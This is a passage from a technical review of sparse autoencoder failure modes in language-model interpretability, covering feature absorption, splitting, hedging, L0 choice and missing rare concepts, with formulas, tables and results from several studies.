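3. On each token, estimate the ablation effect of every latent with integrated gradients, a method that approximates the effect of removing each latent from the model's gradients instead of rerunning the model once per latent.
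4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly. This denominator is fair to the SAE because it excludes tokens that the probe misclassifies.

The researchers chose all three thresholds by inspecting examples. They report that any value between 0.01 and 0.05 would work for the F1 jump, and any value between 0.5 and 3.0 for the gap in ablation effects. The cosine condition is weak because Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and about one random direction in nine would have a cosine above 0.025 with any given probe. The condition mainly serves to avoid running compute-heavy ablations, which provide most of the evidence, on latents that plainly have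 nothing to do with the letter.

Absorption increased with dictionary width and sparsity, and showed no obvious pattern across layers. It varied widely between letters, even within one SAE. The researchers also trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Both the SAEs with an L1 penalty and the TopK SAEs they trained on Llama showed absorption, so absorption is not specific to Gemma or to the JumpReLU design used in Gemma Scope.

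Zhang and colleagues later measured the trend using a version of the test without ablation. In TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents, the average absorption rate across letters was 22% to 32% at an L0 of 20 to 40. In every TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more, it was 2.4% or less. But a higher L0 does not solve the problem. At an L0 of 160, the letter latents in the widest dictionary had a precision of only 0.42, so most of their firings were on words that start with another letter.

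A low absorption rate can also mean that the SAE has no latent for the letter in the first place. The ReLU SAEs in the same study never exceeded 7.8%, but in those with an L0 below about 50, the latents chosen for a letter fired on only 9% to 70% of its tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these SAEs have no latent that represents the letter. *Tree SAE* (2026), which uses the first-letter test to evaluate a new design, counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. Without such a threshold, an SAE with no first-letter latents could score better on absorption than one whose first-letter latents miss some tokens.

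### Where the ablation test stops

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0, the ablation test works only up to layer 17. The model looks up the first letter at the word's position, and around layer 18 its attention heads copy the letter to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. After that, changing the activation at the word has little effect on the answer. Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to continue in later layers, but this test can't detect it there.

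The count is also likely to be too low in the layers it does cover. If two latents share the absorption on a token and each has an ablation effect of 3, neither effect exceeds the other by 1.0, so the token isn't counted. The count also excludes tokens on which the main latent fires at a fifth of its usual strength, as in the partial absorption seen in toy models. A conservative count was sensible for a first demonstration, because each case it includes is hard to explain any other way, but it causes problems when comparing SAEs, because an SAE could lower its score just by spreading absorption over more latents.

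### SAEBench's version of the test

Karvonen and colleagues changed the absorption metric for SAEBench, partly because manual inspection had revealed cases that the original missed. In some SAEs, most cases of absorption were partial, shared between latents, or both. Their version measures how much each latent contributes along the probe direction and uses no ablations.

For a token that the probe classifies correctly, let P be the projection of the model's activation onto the probe direction. Let M be the total that the main latents add along that direction, and B the total from other latents with a positive contribution. If M is less than P, the main latents don't account for all of the letter information, and the token's score is

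$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{B}{B + M}$$

Otherwise the score is 0. The SAE's score is the average over the tokens that the probe gets right. Suppose P is 10, the main latents supply 4 and other latents supply 5. The original test would not count this token because a main latent fired. SAEBench gives it 5/9, or about 0.56. A token like "short", where the main latent does not fire and other latents supply the letter, scores 1.

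This version works at every layer and takes about 26 minutes per SAE on a consumer graphics card, after about half an hour of setup. It also made larger tests practical. Karvonen and colleagues ran it on Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Absorption again got worse as dictionaries got wider. In their own SAEs, absorption also decreased as L0 rose.

Unlike ablation, the projection version provides no evidence that the model uses the absorbing latent's output. Ablating latent 1085 changed the model's answer, whereas a large projection shows only that a latent's output points partly along a direction useful for probing.

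The settings listed for SAEBench are also very permissive. They have no minimum cosine and no limit on how many latents can count as absorbing, so any active latent that points even slightly towards the probe adds to B. If 100 unrelated latents fired at equal strength in random directions, the ones with positive projections would together add about 0.8 times that strength along the probe. A letter latent with a cosine of 0.6 firing at the same strength would add only 0.6 times. The negative projections would roughly cancel the positive ones in the reconstruction, but the score leaves them out. This noise should increase with L0, so it can't explain the opposite trend that SAEBench found, but it does make the absolute scores hard to interpret.

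Later studies have used stricter settings. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, allowed at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1, and required them to supply at least 40% of P. They also reported "full absorption", which requires the main latents to be silent and one other latent to supply at least 40% of P. For standard SAEs with 24,576 latents on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, the results were:

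| SAE | Measure | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | average score | 11.6% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| TopK | full absorption | 22.0% | 22.8% | 17.8% |
| Batch TopK | average score | 9.1% | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| Batch TopK | full absorption | 14.8% | 21.4% | 28.1% |

Three of the four rows get worse as L0 rises, the reverse of the trend in Gemma. The choice of measure explains part of this, since the two TopK rows move in different directions, but it doesn't explain the batch TopK rows, which both get worse. The model may matter too. Karvonen and colleagues found different patterns on Pythia-160M, another small model, and suspect that such models represent spelling less robustly. The finding that absorption exists has held up better across models and metrics than the finding that a higher L0 reduces it.

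### Misses that absorption does not explain

Absorption explains only some of the cases where a letter latent fails to fire. In the wider and sparser TopK SAEs that Zhang and colleagues tested, it explained 50% to 71% of the misses. Across all 36 SAEs, using a single matched latent per letter, it explained 19%. Many of the remaining misses were non-English words. The latent for M, for example, missed Indonesian verbs with the prefix *meN-*. Of 243 such verbs that the probe got right and the letter latents missed, absorption explained only 6. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to the language model, which encodes the first letter of these words only weakly.

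Even when absorption occurs, the absorbing latent is often not a child of the letter in the strict sense the proof requires. In a TopK SAE with 4,000 latents, the S latent missed 682 test tokens. Other latents absorbed 486 of these, with a single latent accounting for 306. That latent fires on "stasis" and "STOR", but also on "isStatic" and "RestController". It detects the letters "st" anywhere in a token, and only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. Other absorbing latents respond to a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause", which don't all share a first letter.

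Zhang and colleagues therefore describe absorption as an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. They report that none of the 7,067 absorbing latents fired mostly on tokens where its letter latent also fired, but this is partly true by definition, because a latent counts as absorbing when it fires and the letter latent does not. Better evidence is that in the six SAEs with the most absorption, about half the tokens on which absorbing latents fired did not start with the letter.

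The "st" latent adds the S direction even when it fires on "RestController", which starts with R. This fits poorly with the explanation based on strict hierarchies, because in the toy models, a child feature that occurred without its parent even 5% of the time led to weaker absorption or to reconstruction errors.

One possible reason is that the model's feature is broader than "starts with S". Zhang and colleagues found that the latent matched to a letter typically means something like "this letter is near the start". These latents fired on 25% to 90% of tokens with the letter in second place, compared with 3% to 27% of tokens with it in neither of the first two places. The latent for B also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". If the model represents letters this way, some of a letter latent's apparent false positives are correct detections of a slightly different feature. This doesn't explain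 why the S latent fails to fire on "short", which starts with S.

The gap also arises somewhat differently in TopK SAEs than in the worked example. There, the general latent's encoder had a negative weight that cancelled its input on "short". Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens on which a narrower latent fired and the letter latent didn't. With 20 latents allowed per token, the letter latent's value before the cut-off was still positive on 85% to 96% of these tokens, but too many other latents had higher values. With 80 or more latents allowed, the letter latent missed the cut-off by a wide margin, with a median rank between 500 and 2,900.

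A researcher could not easily patch the gaps by hand either. In the TopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to cover half the absorbed tokens. To reconstruct "starts with S" from this dictionary, they would have to find dozens of latents with labels about other things.

### Whether spelling is a special case

Spelling probably exaggerates the problem. Every word has a first letter, so thousands of specific words could absorb each letter. Each token is also only one word, so absorbing latents should seldom conflict. The prompts also contain repeated spelling tasks, whereas SAEs learn from ordinary text, where a word's first letter seldom matters. The model may therefore represent the letter more strongly in these prompts than in most of the SAE's training data.

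But the incentive to absorb isn't specific to letters. Karvonen and colleagues list other pairs in which one concept implies another, such as pig and mammal, India and Asia, and red and colour.

Two studies also tested words grouped by meaning. Zhang and colleagues took 16 lists of English words, such as weekdays and months, and checked whether the latent for each list fired only where the latent for its broader group, such as "time", also fired. In 60% of the pairs it did not, compared with 13% when they replaced the list with a random subset of the group. Their test covers only where latents fire, so it doesn't show that the weekday latents supply the missing "time" direction. Dalili and Mahdavi measured that kind of contribution for ten families of related words, and their standard SAEs had higher average absorption scores on the families than on first letters.

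Spelling does not seem to be an extreme case, but its absorption rates are a poor guide to those of other concepts. Even for first letters, average scores range from almost nothing in some of the TopK SAEs on Gemma to 66%, which Dalili and Mahdavi measured for a published SAE on another model, Mistral-7B, with a different version of the metric. A concept like harmful intent differs from a first letter in ways that could raise or lower the rate. It extends over many tokens, and one request can involve several narrower topics at once, which should reduce the benefit of absorption. It also lacks exact labels, so when a harm latent does not activate on a request, researchers have to agree that the request was harmful before they can count a miss.

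## Concepts divided among several latents or mixed into one

Absorption leaves a general latent with gaps, whereas feature splitting replaces it with several narrower latents that each cover some of its cases. Researchers usually notice splitting when they compare dictionaries of different widths. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues compared dictionaries with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents and found one, two and eleven latents for San Francisco, respectively. Chanin and colleagues found a simpler split in a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a capital L and another on those that start with a lowercase l.

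### Detecting a split with a k-sparse probe

To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues fitted k-sparse probes for k from 1 to 15 and looked for jumps in F1. Going from one latent to two raised F1 noticeably for the letter L but hardly at all for N. In cases like L, the jump was 0.05 to 0.1. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

The size of the jump depends on how the cases are divided. If a latent never fires wrongly and covers a share s of the concept's cases, its recall is s and its F1 is 2s/(1 + s). Suppose 85% of the L tokens are lowercase. The lowercase latent alone then has an F1 of 0.92, and adding the capital latent raises it to 1. If n latents cover equal shares, a probe that fires whenever any of its k latents does has

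$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{n+k}$$

If a concept is split equally among eleven latents, F1 is 0.17 for one latent, 0.31 for two and 1 for all eleven. Each added latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, the threshold that Chanin and colleagues use, so their rule would find all eleven. If the concept is split equally among 100 latents, the first has an F1 of 0.02 and the second adds just under 0.02. The rule would stop at one latent, as it would for any equal split among 64 or more, and the concept would seem to be missing from the dictionary.

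### When a split hides the concept

Chanin and colleagues don't regard the split of L into uppercase and lowercase latents as a problem. Both latents are easy to find, and together they cover every L. Whether one latent for L is more useful than two depends on the task.

Someone who wanted every mention of San Francisco would have to find all eleven of its latents, then check against labelled text that together they miss no mentions. The absorbed letters were even harder to work with, because each had dozens of latents whose labels were about other things.

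Splitting doesn't require one concept to imply another, as absorption does in the simplest account. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. If the decoder columns have length 1, this reduces the L1 penalty from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. The larger dictionary has no latent for "blue", even if colour and shape are completely independent. With 50 shapes instead of three, "blue" would be spread over 50 latents.

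A concept can also be the overlap of several latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. A two-latent probe could detect this, because its cut-off can be set so that an input passes only when both latents fire. F1 would jump as it does for capital and lowercase L, but each latent alone would have high recall and low precision, whereas each part of a split concept has high precision and low recall.

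### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

A dictionary can also have too few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the case where an SAE has room for only one of two correlated features. Mixing some of the second feature into the latent for the first lowers the reconstruction error, so training favours a mixture over a latent that represents one feature alone.

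Their simplest case has a parent feature f₁ and a child feature f₂ that never occurs without it. The parent is active alone on 30% of inputs, and both are active on 10%. The SAE has a single latent of length 1, which uses the same direction for its encoder and decoder. If the latent is tilted away from the parent and towards the child by an angle θ, the expected squared error works out as

$$L(\theta) = 0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

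The first term is the error on inputs with the parent alone, and the second is the error on inputs with both. The minimum is where tan 2θ = 2/3, which is a tilt of about 17 degrees:

| Latent | Error, parent alone | Error, both active | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly along the parent | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Tilted 17° towards the child | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |

The mixed latent introduces a small error on the common inputs but greatly reduces the error on the rare ones, which cuts the total error by 30%. Its cosine similarity is 0.96 with the parent and 0.29 with the child.

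Chanin and colleagues also trained single-latent SAEs on data of this kind. When the parent was active on 25% of inputs and the child on a fifth of those, the latent's cosine with the child was about a quarter of its cosine with the parent. The calculation above gives almost the same ratio, 0.24. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the child never occurs without the parent, so mixing it in causes no extra firing.

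The next experiment used two features that were only correlated, so each could occur without the other. With a positive correlation, the SAE's single latent mixed the two features under a weak L1 penalty and represented one feature cleanly under a strong penalty. With a negative correlation, the latent took on a negative component of the second feature, whatever the penalty. SAEs with two latents recovered both features in both cases, so the mixing came from having too few latents.

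Hedging and absorption differ in almost every respect:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Features with their own latent | both | only one |
| Relation between the features | one implies the other | any correlation |
| Encoder and decoder | differ | match |
| Gets worse in | wider dictionaries | narrower dictionaries |

Because of the last row, a researcher who makes a dictionary narrower to reduce absorption will get more hedging.

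The two also cause different errors when a latent is used as a detector. A hedged latent for a parent feature still fires whenever the parent is present, so its recall can be perfect. If the parent is positively correlated with another feature, however, the latent also fires weakly when only the other feature is present, which lowers precision. If the correlation is negative, the latent fires less strongly when both are present, so a threshold may exclude those cases.

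### Measuring mixtures in language models

Chanin and colleagues had to measure hedging indirectly in language models. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, giving that feature a latent should remove that part from the existing latent. They added 64 latents to trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and continued training them, along with copies that had no added latents. They then measured how far the old decoder columns had moved along the directions of the new latents, and subtracted the movement along random directions.

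The old latents moved most in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. The effect shrank as width increased but was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested. In one case, a single added latent came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly for such links. Hedging should affect pairs like this, and absorption can't explain the change because it was in the decoder.

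In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) also found less mixing in wider dictionaries. For each concept in a labelled dataset, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. For four parts of speech, all four lists shared about 38% of their units in Gemma 2 2B itself, about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 latents and less in one with 65,000. They also scored how distinct a unit's activations are for different concepts, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for fully separate ones. The average for parts of speech was 0.34 in the model, 0.54 in the narrower SAE and 0.60 in the wider one.

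However, these scores don't show that the wide dictionary has recovered the concepts. A unit that fires for only one concept gets a score of 1, even if it misses nearly all the concept's cases. A latent that fires only on a few rare nouns would therefore get a perfect score, and some of the improvement with width may come from splitting concepts among more latents.

### When too few latents can fire

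A dictionary with enough latents will still mix features if too few latents can fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) began with five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. The first was positively correlated with the other four. A batch TopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first, even though training had started from the correct solution. When they made the correlations negative, those latents took on a negative component of the first feature instead. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter, because the two rarely occur together.

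Their proof shows why training moves away from the correct dictionary. Consider the inputs, A, on which features i and j are both active but only i's latent makes the cut. If i's latent tilts slightly towards j, by an amount ε, it can supply some of the missing feature. The error on these inputs falls in proportion to ε, while on all other inputs it rises only with ε². With m for the strength of a feature, the slope of the expected error at the correct solution is

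$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

This is negative whenever such inputs exist, so a small enough tilt always lowers the error. The formula predicts a positive mixture even for uncorrelated features, but the trained toy SAEs mixed only correlated features, and the mixture had the same sign as the correlation. This is probably because the proof leaves out biases. A bias can account for a feature's average level, so mixing then lowers the error only when features are correlated.

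The paper also gives a numerical example with two latents, only one of which can fire at a time. One feature is active alone on 40% of inputs, and both are active on another 40%. The correct pair of latents has an expected error of 0.4. If the first latent mixes the two features in a ratio of 6 to 4, the error falls to 0.154. The second latent is then not needed, because its feature never occurs alone. In the absorbing solution, the first latent represents its own feature exactly and the second points along the sum of the two features, which reduces the error to zero. A tight limit on active latents can therefore cause either mixing or absorption, depending on whether a spare latent is available.

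In a larger toy model, with 50 features of which 11 were active on average, the researchers compared a trained SAE with one they had built from the true features, both with an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, which in this case would have favoured the wrong dictionary. Every latent mixed features when the SAE was trained with an L0 of 5. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but many latents were still correct.

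The right L0 for a language model SAE is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder columns to look for it. Columns are more alike when many latents contain a bit of the same feature. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. Scores on more than 100 k-sparse probing tasks also peaked near an L0 of 200. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100. For one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, so the measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one.

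In the first-letter tests, letter latents did best at a lower L0, between 25 and 100. Part of the difference may come from the tests, because at least some of the probing results allowed 16 latents, so a concept split among several could still score well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found signs that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so there may be no L0 that suits every concept in a dictionary.

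### Swapping latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs of any size find "canonical units", a unique, complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small and also used two Gemma Scope SAEs.

To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used the cosine similarity between decoder columns as a guide. In GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve reconstruction, and they classed these as novel.

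Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. Adding these to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%, roughly half of the difference in error between the two SAEs. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3. The other latents mostly represented the same information as the smaller SAE's latents, and replacing the smaller SAE's latents with them almost always reduced the number of active latents. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both "blue" and "square".

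These differences come mainly from width. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

To test whether latents can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on another SAE's decoder columns in place of activations. The original SAE had 49,152 latents. The new one, which they call a meta-SAE, had 2,304 meta-latents and reconstructed each column from an average of four. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split the latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

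Leask and colleagues then gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It chose correctly in 73% of 1,000 trials, compared with 20% expected by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's decoder columns with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in large dictionaries are often combinations of those in small ones.

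The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein. The parts it finds also depend on the width and sparsity chosen for it, and nothing shows that they are more basic than the original latents. At least one part, the capital E, is what absorption would leave in the Einstein latent's decoder column. A latent that the meta-SAE splits may therefore be a flawed version of a valid feature.

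### Whether a concept has a right size

Leask and colleagues think no single SAE width is best and recommend choosing one to suit the task. When they used single latents to detect concepts in eight datasets, the effect of width on accuracy varied between datasets. On this view, an SAE that separates capital from lowercase L has not failed, because "starts with L" is only one of several reasonable ways to divide the data, and a test should not require a latent for it.

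Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue the opposite, that models do have basic features and that larger SAEs find more of them. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a small dictionary recovers the most common features, and a larger one keeps these and adds rarer ones. The number of active latents has to match what the features require. The result extends to parent and child features, provided their strengths vary enough that one latent cannot stand in for both.

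They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers, using TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the decoder columns in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine of at least 0.7. This is compatible with the stitching results, in which many of the larger SAE's latents had no match in the smaller one. Between SAEs trained on different data, 26% to 59% of the columns matched. For principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't use sparsity, at most 15% of the components matched.

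Peng and colleagues also followed a concept that disappeared and came back. For one of the embedding models, these are the recall figures for the best "starts with a" latent on texts with three different two-letter beginnings:

| Dictionary width | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of the cases, and each also contained some of the "a" direction.

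Their explanation connects hedging and splitting. Suppose a model represents "pet", "dog" and "cat" as three features. If an SAE has only one latent for them, the best option is "pet" with a little of "dog" and "cat" mixed in. With two latents, the best pair is "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With three latents, each feature can have its own.

However, the SAEs in the table differed in how many latents they could use per text as well as in width. The two smaller SAEs could use 32, and the largest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every width, the dip in the middle disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mostly come from allowing too few active latents, which agrees with *Sparse but Wrong*.

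It is less clear that the same remedy works inside a language model, since a higher L0 also made the letter latents in Gemma's SAEs less precise. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. They also use the latents of their largest dictionary as proxies for the basic features, but those latents might themselves split in a dictionary ten times as wide.

Even if concepts have no right size, that would explain only some of the failures. A person might reasonably have separate concepts for capital and lowercase L, or for different parts of San Francisco, but not for words that start with S except "short", or for French poetry minus some Harry Potter. In the toy models, where the true features are known, mixtures like these are wrong. Size also can't explain why a probe that can use many latents at once still does worse than a linear probe on the activations. If a concept has only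 been divided into smaller parts, a k-sparse probe with a large enough k should do as well as the linear probe.

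## Concepts that get no latent of their own

Some known concepts seem to have no latent at all, not even an incomplete or mixed one. In the best-known example, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to list the boroughs of London. It could name all of them, along with tens of individual streets in many of them. Yet in their largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, they found latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs and none for the other 13 or so.

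### Searching for a concept's latent

The search used no labelled data. For each concept, the researchers did the following:

1. They gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents fired on the last token.
2. They took the five latents with the strongest activations and had Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what each one fires on.
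3. A person read the five explanations and judged whether any of them named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would not count, but one about mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, would just pass.

This procedure can miss latents that exist. A borough's latent might have only the sixth-strongest activation, fire on an earlier token, or have an explanation too vague for the judge to accept. The procedure also checks only that a latent exists, so a latent that fired on the test prompt but on few other mentions of the borough would still count. The 60% is therefore not the share of boroughs that the SAE recovered cleanly.

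Templeton and colleagues did not report a linear probe for each borough. The model can list the boroughs, but that doesn't prove that the middle layer, where the researchers trained the SAE, represents each one as a direction. They think the most likely explanation for the missing borough features is that the model has many more features than they found, and that they might find more of them with larger dictionaries.

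### How common a concept has to be

To find out what determines whether a concept has a latent, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts expressed by a single, fairly unambiguous word and counted how often each word appears in text resembling the SAE's training data. They counted by plain text search, so uses of the verb "lead" inflated the count for the metal.

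Elements that the text mentions often almost always had a latent, and those it mentions rarely or never did not. In all four categories, larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed was about the same in each category. It depended on the number of alive latents, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept had a 50% chance of having a latent at a frequency slightly below

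$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

For the three dictionaries, the rule works out as follows:

| Dictionary width | Dead latents | Alive latents | Frequency for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | about 1 in 12 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest but has only about 11 times as many alive latents, so it reaches concepts only about 11 times rarer.

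The loss suggests why common concepts come first. Suppose a feature of strength a is present on a share f of tokens, and no other latent represents it. Leaving it out adds a² to the squared error on each of those tokens. Giving it a latent removes that error and costs λa in L1 penalty. Ignoring shrinkage, the average saving per token is

$$f\,(a^2 - \lambda a)$$

Frequency multiplies the whole expression, so it affects how much a latent reduces the loss but not whether it does. If there are too few latents for every feature, those for common features reduce the loss most. Strength matters even more than frequency, because when λ is small, a latent for a feature twice as strong reduces the loss by the same amount at about a quarter of the frequency. Templeton and colleagues related latents only to frequency, so differences in strength might explain some of the exceptions to their rule.

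They also speculate that the rule is linked to Zipf's law, the observation that the nth most common item in a collection is often about 1/n as common as the first. If concepts follow this law and a dictionary covers the N most common ones, the rarest concept it covers has a frequency proportional to 1/N, which matches the rule.

A missing latent could mean that the concept was too rare in the SAE's training data, or that the language model itself represents the concept weakly because it was rare in the model's training data. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the SAE and the model were trained on similar mixtures of text, so the same concepts are rare in both.

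### A concept seen once in a billion tokens

By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion alive latents to have about an even chance of including one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is 83 times as many as are alive in the 34-million-latent dictionary. If 65% of latents were again dead, the dictionary would need about 2.9 billion in total. With activations of 4,000 numbers, the encoder and decoder for a single layer would need 8 trillion weights for the alive latents alone.

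The dictionary would also need more training data. Templeton and colleagues point out that if a concept must appear a fixed number of times for an SAE to learn it, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so it would rise by a factor of about 83 × 83, or nearly 7,000. Better training methods could reduce this, for example by leaving fewer latents dead.

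The model may well have learned a good deal about such a concept, because it would appear 10,000 times in a training set of ten trillion tokens.

A concept without a latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues stress that several latents can encode it jointly, as in their New York City example. Similarly, a latent for London districts and a few for what each is known for might together distinguish Hackney from Harrow. A search of the dictionary for a Hackney latent would find nothing, but a probe on the reconstruction might still detect the concept.

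In other cases, the smaller dictionary seems to have nothing related to the concept. The dictionaries with 4 million and 34 million latents contain a group of latents for earthquakes, but none of the nearest latents in the 1-million-latent dictionary seemed related to earthquakes. If the group had come from feature splitting, the smaller dictionary would have had a broader earthquake latent.

### A synthetic test with room for every feature

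In Claude 3 Sonnet, a rare concept may lack a latent because the SAE has too few latents to cover every concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs that had enough. It used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them, with strengths mostly near 1. It then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so every SAE could have matched the true dictionary, and measured the cosine between each true feature and its closest decoder column.

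In one version, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, feature frequencies had a long tail, as they do in language models, ranging from about 6% of inputs to about one in 300,000. The four designs included a Matryoshka SAE, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
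| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 features | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. The researchers think TopK succeeded because it applies a strict limit to every input, which makes training less likely to settle on another way of reconstructing the data.

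When feature frequencies were long-tailed, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance and recovered almost exclusively the most common features. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for about 99%, so a dictionary could lack the other 57% and reconstruct the data almost as well. Explained variance alone could not distinguish the dictionary that contained nearly 1,400 of the true features from those that contained about 250.

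The rule from Claude 3 Sonnet would put the 50% point at roughly one input in 3,200, but these dictionaries also stopped at much more common features. If the SAEs recovered features strictly in order of frequency, TopK stopped at features that appear in about one input in 1,100, and the other designs at about one in 35. There was a latent for every feature, so a shortage of latents can't be the reason. Rare features provide very little training signal, and latents can lower the loss faster by helping to reconstruct common ones.

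### How realistic the synthetic test is

The researchers chose 32 features per dimension, compared with about two in earlier synthetic tests, because SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. But researchers choose an SAE's width, so it doesn't reveal how many features a model has.

The test is also very crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in one direction or the other. If 20 features are active at strength 1, their overlaps with any absent feature add up to a random error of about

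$$\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$$

With an error that large, about 40 absent features would give a reading above 1 on a typical input, twice the number of features present. By the same calculation, 100 active features in Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, would cause an error of about 0.21, and fewer than one absent feature in a million would give a reading above 1. The number of active features in Gemma is unknown, and its feature directions are probably not random, but the synthetic problem could easily be much harder than the real one. The synthetic problem is still solvable, since TopK solved it when frequencies were equal.

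In another respect the test is too easy, because its features are independent of one another. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* argues that because three designs fail even here, a more realistic test would only be harder. Adding correlations and hierarchies would make the test harder, because they cause hedging and absorption, but adding dimensions would make it both more realistic and easier.

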